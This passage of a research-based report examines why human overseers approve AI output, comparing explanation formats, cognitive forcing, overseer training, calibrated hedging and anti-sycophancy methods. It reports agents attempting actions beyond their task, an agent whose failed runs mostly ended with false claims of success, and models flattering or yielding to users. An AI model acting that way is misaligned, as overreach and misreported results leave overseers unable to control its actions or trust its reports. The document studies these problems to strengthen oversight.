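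Approval rates vary a good deal with the set-up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested agents that tried to do more than their task called for. People approved 40% and 46% of these actions in the two conditions where they had not written rules for the agent in advance. The rate was 67% among people who had written rules, but their rules affected which requests they saw, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

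| Who was deciding, and on what | Approved | Should they have refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users, permission requests | 97% | Rarely |
| Claude Code users, plans | 61% | Unknown |
| Anthropic's testers, one dangerous command each | 86% | Always |
| Participants without rules of their own, overreaching actions | 40% and 46% | Always |

The second row is the most interesting for a study of wording. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Claude presents a plan once, before the work begins, in prose that a person can argue with. Users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found an error, so the figure doesn't prove that they check plans better than commands. It does show that the same people who routinely approve commands will reject plans.

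Plans also helped in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 48 participants that compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates a web browser. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on a plan, but participants' ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that the moment needed their judgment.

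### Is awareness enough?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a modest requirement, that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The old flight experiments suggest that awareness solves only part of the problem. In a second study, with 144 students, Skitka's group explained automation bias to some of them and told them how to avoid it. This training made no significant difference to how many unannounced events the students missed, but the researchers later reported that it reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically do what they require at each decision.

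Developers of high-risk systems have some time to work this out, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

### How much room does this leave for wording?

The radiologists accepted errors when shown only a category, the students when given short instructions, and the people checking emissions figures when given one plain sentence, all without compliments or words like "clearly". People can therefore over-rely on a system that doesn't use stock phrases, and if they approve its output by habit, removing such phrases would leave most of the overreliance in place.

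Stock phrases can't discourage many objections from people who already rarely object. If testers reject only 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, no wording can lower that rate by more than five percentage points. An experimenter who added "Great question" to requests to approve those commands would probably find no effect, and might wrongly conclude that phrases never matter. The same phrases could discourage more objections in plans and summaries, where people still object fairly often.

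Stock phrases may matter more or less to a hurried reader depending on what that reader looks at, and a phrase within an agent's reasoning can't influence someone who never opens it. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it was too long or took too much attention. One said that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

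Busy overseers may read only the short message at the end of a task, which can be a very poor guide to whether the task succeeded. *CURA* (2026) followed an agent through 361 computer tasks and found that 90% of its failed runs still ended with a claim of success. If one run in four fails and every successful run also ends with such a claim, reading the claim should lower an overseer's estimate of the chance of failure only from 25% to 23%. This is a false or empty claim about the work, not a stock phrase in the strict sense, but an overseer who approves the work because of an "All done" has treated it as evidence.

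Older research on persuasion gives some reason to think that inattentive readers rely more on surface features. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, strong or weak, for a new university exam. Students who would not have to take the exam were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, whatever their quality, while students who expected to take it responded to how good the arguments were. If overseers behave the same way, a reply's apparent thoroughness should influence them more when they are tired or have no stake in the result. Consistent with this, Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which users of language models took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. But nobody seems to have varied both stock phrases and workload in the same experiment, which would be needed to answer the question.

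Hurried readers may also assume that a claim without a hedge needs no checking, which leaves them dependent on the model to hedge when it should. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four current models statistics that were too weak to show cause and effect. The models warned about this in 92 to 100% of replies when the request was framed as academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18% when it asked for practical advice. Busy managers usually ask for practical advice, so the warning tends to be missing for the readers least likely to think of it themselves.

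Wording could also encourage pushback, but repeating a warning doesn't seem to work. In Skitka's second experiment, half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. They missed as many unannounced events as the others, unsurprisingly, since the word appeared only when the aid had announced something. The browser experiment suggests using warnings more selectively. If people step in when they can see that a moment needs their judgment, a sentence such as "this command deletes the March sales data and cannot be undone" is more likely to stop them than a general request to review carefully. Such a warning works by adding information, and it would have to be rare, because an overseer who sees one on every request will soon click through those as well.

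## Which ways of presenting explanations keep overseers critical?

A specific warning helps only if a person or another program already knows that an output is risky. For ordinary outputs, designers can change what overseers see and in what order. For example, they can add the case against an answer, or hide the answer until overseers have given their own. Several of these designs lead people to accept fewer wrong outputs, but few clearly make people better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and most take extra time or make the system less popular.

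### Arguments for and against the answer

Most explanations argue only for the answer they accompany. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested what happens when people also see arguments against it. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants knew enough maths, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but probably few could have solved the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

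One group saw only the answers. Three others also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a short summary of it, or a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. The table shows how often each group accepted the answers, along with discrimination (d′) and the decision criterion (c) calculated from those rates.

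| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. Post-hoc explanations did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. People told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than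 with none, and about as well with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. Only the two-sided explanation achieved this without making people readier to accept answers in general, so people who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers.

Even this advantage is uncertain. Each rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the main text reports no significance tests. Earlier work does offer some support. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that two-sided explanations reduced overreliance when people used a language model to check facts, although people did no better with them than with a search engine.

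A two-sided explanation can help by showing people where to look for a mistake. R1 solved one maths problem correctly, and one argument against its answer was that a wrong sign in one step would have led to a different option. Other arguments, such as the possibility that software had miscalculated part of the answer, could be made against almost any answer. An overseer can check the sign, but a general doubt about software is no more useful than a stock phrase such as "Honest caveat: one comparison never tells the whole story."

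Arguments against a right answer may also mislead people who know the subject. When participants said they already knew how to solve a problem, they judged 80% of answers correctly if they saw only the answer and 62% if they saw a two-sided explanation. When they thought they could solve it given more time, they did better with the two-sided explanation (64% compared with 47%). Few participants claimed to know a solution, so the first difference may be due to chance. Two-sided explanations can also be twice as long as one-sided ones, because the model could write up to 250 words for each side.

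### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The best-known kind has people work out their own answer first, so that they have something to compare the advice with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In others, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three steps did not differ significantly in their effects, so the results are not specific to answering first.

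When the AI's suggestion was wrong and people saw it at once, they followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing step, they followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who worked without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

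Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57% correct, compared with 56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the suggestion was right. At those rates, the gains and losses would roughly cancel if one suggestion in five were wrong. People also found the system more complex with a forcing step. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

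Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that forcing steps give people information only about the machine's recommendation, so someone who doubts it learns nothing about the alternatives.

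People can also give up their own answer once they see a different one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) asked 400 people two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. About half of the advice was deliberately wrong. When wrong advice differed from their first answer, people who saw it in its ordinary form switched to it 56% of the time.

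Of three other groups, one saw the advice with a disclaimer, one saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and one saw a version that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The d′ and c values are calculated from the other figures.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
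|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People seemed to follow less of the right advice too, though that drop was not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed.

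The disclaimer was a stock phrase that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and appeared unchanged with both right and wrong advice. So a phrase that gives no clue to which answers are wrong may still help people find them, perhaps by prompting them to check. But this result comes from only two questions and was barely significant (p = 0.04). The disclaimer did not significantly improve the same ratio in a second task, in which people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that its effect may fade as people get used to seeing it.

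When the advice in the jar task left the answer implicit, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved their estimate towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People spent nearly twice as long on the implicit advice as others spent on the ordinary version, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate.

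Asking people to question an answer's assumptions may be more practical than asking them to produce an answer of their own. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts from GPT-4o for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. Before their final review, some people answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.

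Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Adding the "what if" questions did not reduce it further, though people considered those questions more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues measured overreliance from the feedback participants wrote to the AI, so their study tests whether people raise objections. However, GPT-4o also wrote the list of assumptions. For the sales figure, a useful list would include "the percentage is based on the earlier total", but a model that overlooked this assumption in its calculation might leave it off the list too.

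### Making the check cheaper

Forcing steps make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. The alternative is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not always consciously. On this view, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone.

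Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits was the correct way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 squares by 50), where finding the exit without help took the most work, but not noticeably in small or medium ones. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right, up") was much harder to follow, and people who read it accepted about as many wrong exits as people who saw no explanation. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted no wrong exits, but only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead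 of one cent.

These explanations worked partly because the researchers made sure each one showed the error. A language model's post-hoc explanation may not contain the mistake that led to the answer, so even a careful check of the explanation could miss it. Links to sources, which helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones in the experiment with the fictional model Theta, avoid this problem because they let people check the claim itself.

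Other work also suggests that people benefit from having more to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which splitting a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit made it easier for them to verify the results. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of a solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the whole solution.

### Marking or hiding doubtful content

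If software can estimate which claims are doubtful, it can direct overseers to them. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting based on the probability that GPT-4o had assigned to each word. Words below about 37% appeared in red, and those between about 37% and 61% in pink. But a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the sentence differently. In the reply about sales, "rose" might have a low probability because "increased" would have worked as well, while the wrong "20%" might have a high one. People also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice.

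Another option is to remove the doubtful claims. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 fellow IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Each participant read four biographies, judged whether one statement about each person was correct, and could look the person up on Wikipedia.

| How the biography appeared | Correct judgments | Trust in the system, out of 5 |
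|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

People trusted the system significantly more when the doubtful parts were missing or vague than in any other version. They also made significantly more correct judgments than people who saw the doubtful parts highlighted, but not significantly more than people who saw the unchanged text. Highlighting may have discouraged checking. People opened the Wikipedia link for 37% of the biographies with highlighting and 58% of the unchanged ones, but the differences in link use were not significant.

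Hiding worked when human annotators had already identified the false facts, so Do and Geyer could remove or blur every one. Real software would miss some. Suppose 20 of a report's 100 claims are wrong, and the software hides 15 of them along with 5 correct ones. The overseer then sees 80 claims, of which 5, or about 6%, are wrong. The text is now better for someone who only wants to use it, but people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and higher trust could make them check even less. The overseer also cannot restore the five correct claims without seeing what the software removed. Hiding doubtful claims therefore suits readers better than overseers, unless overseers can open the hidden text.

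### Rewriting explanations into one plain style

The most direct remedy for stock phrases would be to have software rewrite every explanation in the same plain style before an overseer sees it. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes part of such a system for medication instructions for patients. Software generates a plain-language version and scores it for readability, preserved meaning and factual consistency. If a score is too low, or the text includes safety-critical content, a person must review it before release. The paper reports no user study.

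None of the experiments described so far tests whether overseers catch more errors after this kind of rewriting. The closest evidence suggests a modest benefit at best. Park and colleagues found that people reported errors only slightly more often when reasoning was worded neutrally rather than confidently, and Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral style did not reduce the effect of validation.

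Rewriting could also remove useful information. If the model had written "Unit sales rose 20%, although I took the percentage of the new total," a program told to cut hedges and comments about the model's own work might shorten this to "Unit sales rose 20%." The text would be plainer, but it would omit the only clause that reveals the mistake. An automatic comparison of meaning might miss the omission if the rest of the text stayed the same.

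Awkward or confusing passages can also be useful. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Perhaps some traces were confusing because the reasoning had gone wrong. Rewriting them to be clear could hide this. Similarly, if a rewrite resolved a contradiction or filled in a missing step, the overseer would be checking an argument that the first model never made.

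Deleting stock phrases would be safer than rewriting sentences. A program could delete a fixed list of greetings, compliments and closing offers, keep every hedge about a specific claim, and leave the original text one click away. To test this, an experimenter could show overseers the same outputs in their original form, with the listed phrases deleted, and fully rewritten. Some of the wrong outputs should contain a hedge that points to the error, to measure the harm from losing the hedge.

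### A review screen for the sales figure

In the wrapped reply about sales, the analyst reads a compliment and an announcement of steps before reaching the claim, and the calculation never appears. A review screen could reverse this order:

> **Claim:** Unit sales rose 20%.
>
> **Figures:** 40 units before, 50 units after (each links to the sales table)
>
> **Calculation:** (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20%
>
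> **What is wrong with this result?** A figure · The calculation · Something else · I checked it and found no error
>
> **Model's full reply:** click to open

This design is an illustration and hasn't been tested. It makes checking easy because the analyst only has to notice that the calculation divides by 50 instead of 40. The calculation must come from the formula or code that produced the figure, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards might write a different calculation. For a simple percentage, software could also calculate the correct result from the two numbers and display 25% next to the model's 20%.

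The question invites an objection before the analyst reads the model's arguments. It also offers "something else", wording that helped patients raise further concerns in the American study of doctors. Each response takes one click because, in the study by Beck and colleagues, people made fewer corrections when they had to enter the correct value. After many correct reports, though, analysts may click "I checked it and found no error" as automatically as they once clicked "approve".

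A question that presupposes an error could also make analysts reject more correct figures. In the earlier invented example, overseers shown bare text accepted 72 of 80 right outputs and 8 of 20 wrong ones. If the question only made them more suspicious, moving the criterion from −0.51 to 0, they would accept about 62 right outputs and 4 wrong ones. If the visible calculation instead raised discrimination from 1.53 to 2.5 and left the criterion unchanged, they would accept about 77 right outputs and 5 wrong ones. Both changes reduce the number of wrong outputs accepted by a similar amount, but the question leads to about 15 more right outputs being rejected than the calculation does. A company that can make only one of these changes should choose the calculation.

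No single line of arithmetic can support a claim such as "sales rose because of the March advertising". For such a claim, the screen could show one argument for it and one against, as long as the argument against includes something to check, such as whether sales also rose in regions that had no advertising. A company might prefer to have a second model do the checking, but Chen and colleagues found that automated reviewers can also be swayed by how a procedure is presented, so adding one would not fully solve the problem.

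## Can overseers and models be trained to resist the effect?

Instead of changing the review screen, a company could train its analysts to catch more errors, or choose a model trained to write more plainly. Researchers who train people usually measure the decisions those people make, but researchers who change models usually measure only the text the models produce. None of the training for people described here dealt specifically with stock phrases.

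### Practising with a system that fails

Seeing a system fail can do much more than hearing that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students. For the other half it missed two, and the experimenter told them so.

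In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in practice. When the aid missed another fault later, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in practice, but operators in a real control room who learned this way would miss a real fault first.

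The benefit was also narrow. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and her co-authors describe an earlier experiment in which students practised with wrong diagnoses instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had failed to announce. An analyst who practises on wrong percentages may similarly get better at checking percentages but no better at noticing that a warehouse is missing from the summary.

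Two years later, in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar simulation, in which the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid made a mistake at the end, 20.4% of the students who had not seen it fail followed its advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had. These were only nine people and two people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. In the longer, two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others.

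Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. So a company that logs which overseers click on a source can't assume that those overseers checked the claim.

### Making people answer for accuracy

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported another experiment with a flight simulator and an imperfect aid, which tested the effect of accountability. They told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance, their accuracy, their speed, or how well they kept the marker on its target. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Being accountable only for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit.

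A company that counts how many reports an analyst approves per hour holds the analyst accountable for speed. To hold analysts accountable for accuracy, it would have to recheck a sample of their decisions or plant known errors in the reports. It should also count needless rejections, because an analyst who is blamed only for missed errors can avoid blame by rejecting everything.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments on failures and accountability suggest that they can reduce it, although some participants still followed wrong advice.

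### Learning to recognise persuasion

Inoculation means practising resistance to a persuasive argument or technique on weakened examples of it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it to teach people about AI and traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. To inoculate overseers against boosters such as "clearly", a trainer might show them the word in front of an obviously wrong sum before they encounter it in front of a subtle error.

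*AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable information from misinformation without making them generally distrustful. But it also cites five studies, with 7,286 participants, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique but didn't help them tell true claims from false ones unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Similarly, an analyst who recognises "Sharp question" as flattery won't necessarily know that the percentage is wrong.

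Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach both skills. They gave some of their 749 American participants a briefing on 13 groups of persuasive strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and had them practise on three claims with feedback. The full briefing added a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not by itself make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were. Seven were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by GPT-4o.

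The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. For unfamiliar topics, it widened the gap by a significant 0.42 points. A secondary measure, the chance that a participant rated a true claim above a false one, rose from 76% to 80%, equivalent to a rise in d′ from about 1.0 to 1.2. Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so the briefing did not simply make people more suspicious of all claims.

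The reminder mattered more for one language model. When Guo and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, it rated true claims less believable (4.82, down from 5.26) but did not rate false ones any lower. With the reminder, it separated true from false claims much better than it had with no briefing. A company that tells a second model reviewing the first to distrust confident wording may also need to tell it that correct reports contain such wording.

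A much shorter warning can also reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. Their attitudes changed about 48% less than those of people who read no warning. In the pooled results, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI.

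### More discerning, or only more suspicious?

Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also made people resist accurate advice, and most of their questions, such as whether to build denser housing, had no right answer. Testing this is crucial for overseers, because training that only makes people more suspicious leads them to reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones.

Teaching people about an AI's limits can backfire. In a 2025 trial, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave high-school students maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce this, but those who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

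*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study with a similarly disappointing result. Inoculation lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not stop its specific errors from influencing their reasoning. Other kinds of teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy lessons improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task, although using a model more thoughtfully does not necessarily mean catching its errors.

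### An exercise with stock phrases

The training that worked best gave people practice on the kind of error they would later face, and an exercise for overseers could do the same. Each trainee would review 40 short reports, 20 correct and 20 with a planted error. Every report would have two versions, one with stock phrases added and one without. A program would randomly choose which version each trainee saw, so that half of the correct reports and half of the incorrect ones contained stock phrases.

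After each decision, the trainee would immediately see whether the report was correct and, if not, where the mistake was. This matters because, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an advisor's record significantly changed how much people relied on the advisor only when they learned the right answers. At the end, the trainee would see four acceptance rates, for right and wrong reports with and without stock phrases. Someone who accepted eight of the ten wrong reports with stock phrases and four of the ten without might learn something about their own habits. A gap that size could still be chance, so a company should pool many trainees' results before concluding anything about the phrases.

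Errors must be equally common in the versions with and without stock phrases. If the designer planted them only in reports with stock phrases, trainees would learn to reject anything that began with "Great question", including correct reports. The errors should include missing figures and steps as well as wrong sums, because the students in the spacecraft simulation improved only on the kind of failure they had practised. Since half of the practice reports contain errors, trainees might become too suspicious for a job in which only one report in fifty does. A final round with a realistic error rate would help them readjust.

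A second group could practise only on reports without stock phrases, to test whether the training needs to include them. Both groups would review new reports a few weeks later, without feedback. If they did equally well on reports with stock phrases, general practice in finding errors would be enough.

### Training hedges to carry information

A developer can also train a model so that its wording reflects its chance of being right. In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues called this linguistic calibration. They defined a model's text as calibrated if readers can use it to make accurate probability estimates. For example, about 70% of the claims that readers consider 70% likely after reading the text should be true.

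Band and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model to state how confident it was in its claims. They then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a passage on a topic, a second model played the reader and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the reward depended on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Take a claim that is true with probability q, and suppose the text leads the reader to estimate p. The expected reward is then

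q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is highest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, it is −0.61 for text that conveys 70% confidence, −0.69 for text that leaves the reader at 50%, and −1.39 for text that conveys 99%. In this case, a model that sounds almost certain does worse than one that gives the reader no help. After this training, the model was better calibrated than models trained only to be factual, and about as accurate.

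Also in 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used a related method, training models with a simulated listener and favouring right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. People judging the models' answers then accepted 47% fewer wrong ones than before the training and about as many right ones, so their discrimination between right and wrong answers improved. The trained model also declined to answer more often when it was likely to be wrong, so hedging may not explain the whole gain.

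In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues extended the approach to models that reason before answering, by rewarding both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. These methods need questions with known answers, so they are harder to apply to a claim such as "sales rose because of the March advertising", where nobody may ever find out whether the model's confidence was justified.

### Taking style out of the score

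Developers can also try to stop rewarding wording that raters happen to like. The team behind Chatbot Arena published a method in 2024 for its public ranking of models, which is based on votes between pairs of replies. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γx))

Here, s is each model's strength, x is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. The team measured style by length and by the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect, and some models that wrote long, heavily formatted replies fell in the ranking once the formula accounted for style.

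The same idea would work for a stock phrase in a reward model. If x is 1 when only reply A opens with "Great question", the fitted γ in the earlier invented example would be about 0.096, the small bonus that raters gave the opener. A developer who left out that term when scoring replies would stop rewarding the opener. In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues did something similar for length by training a reward model with two outputs, one of which captured the effect of length, and then discarding that output.

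This correction adjusts only for the features that a developer thinks to measure. It can also overcorrect, because longer replies are sometimes better. And it doesn't help when raters overlook a wrong figure, because they don't lower the reply's score for it.

### Asking the model a question

Users can get less sycophantic replies without any training, by asking a question instead of stating a view. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested 440 prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, was also reworded as a statement, a belief or a conviction. Two models scored the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to the other prompts scored higher by 24% of the scale. Sycophancy rose further when users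 expressed more certainty or wrote "I believe" instead of "the user believes".

The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting. By this logic, an analyst should ask "What is the percentage increase from 40 to 50?" rather than write "I'm convinced it's 20%". But the prompts had no clear right answers, and two of the three models tested also served as judges.

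Simply telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this instruction on cases in which the user was one of two parties. It had little effect on a small Qwen model and made GPT-4.1 significantly biased against the user. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had more success teaching models to consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, which still responded to genuine evidence.

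Overseers need a model to keep responding to correct objections. A model that never gives in to pressure would also reject the analyst's correct objection that 10 out of 40 is 25%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, try to avoid it by splitting the reward into five parts, so that training scores factual correctness separately from resistance to pressure. Their method reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a standard test.

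Of all these changes to models, only calibrated wording has been through a test of whether people accept fewer errors.

| Remedy | What researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Failures during practice | People's decisions about an aid's diagnoses |
| Accountability for accuracy | People's decisions in a flight simulator |
| Briefings and warnings about persuasion | People's beliefs and political attitudes |
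| A text about ChatGPT's limits | Students' acceptance of right and wrong suggestions |
| Hedges trained to match accuracy | People's acceptance of right and wrong answers, and the text itself |
| Style control | Rankings of models and the text itself |
| Questions in place of statements, and training against sycophancy | The text itself |

### Is banning phrases only cosmetic?

Some developers have banned specific phrases. The instructions Anthropic published for its Claude 4 models in May 2025 told them not to open a reply by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. Other guidelines address flattery and confidence more generally. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, stated in 2025 that a model should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. It also ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident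 wrong answer last. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

More recent announcements focus on readability. Wu and colleagues report that an OpenAI note from September 2026 addresses stock terminology and low-value detail in two GPT-6 models, and that Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5.5 as putting the main point earlier. They add that these announcements give design goals and selected examples, but not how often the habits occur.

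The main objection to banning phrases is that, as Wu and colleagues warn, a model may change its words but keep its judgments. A model that can't write "Great question" can still endorse a bad plan. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) made this worry more concrete by asking 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Newer models tended to agree less when a user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally, which looks like resistance to sycophancy. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. One OpenAI model's agreement fell by 28 points with the first wording and rose by 48 points with the second.

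These models seem to have learned to resist particular wording rather than the pressure behind it. Parikh could not establish whether training caused this, and the resistance also depended on how he phrased the neutral question. Still, a developer who tested only with "right?" would greatly overestimate how much the newer models had improved.

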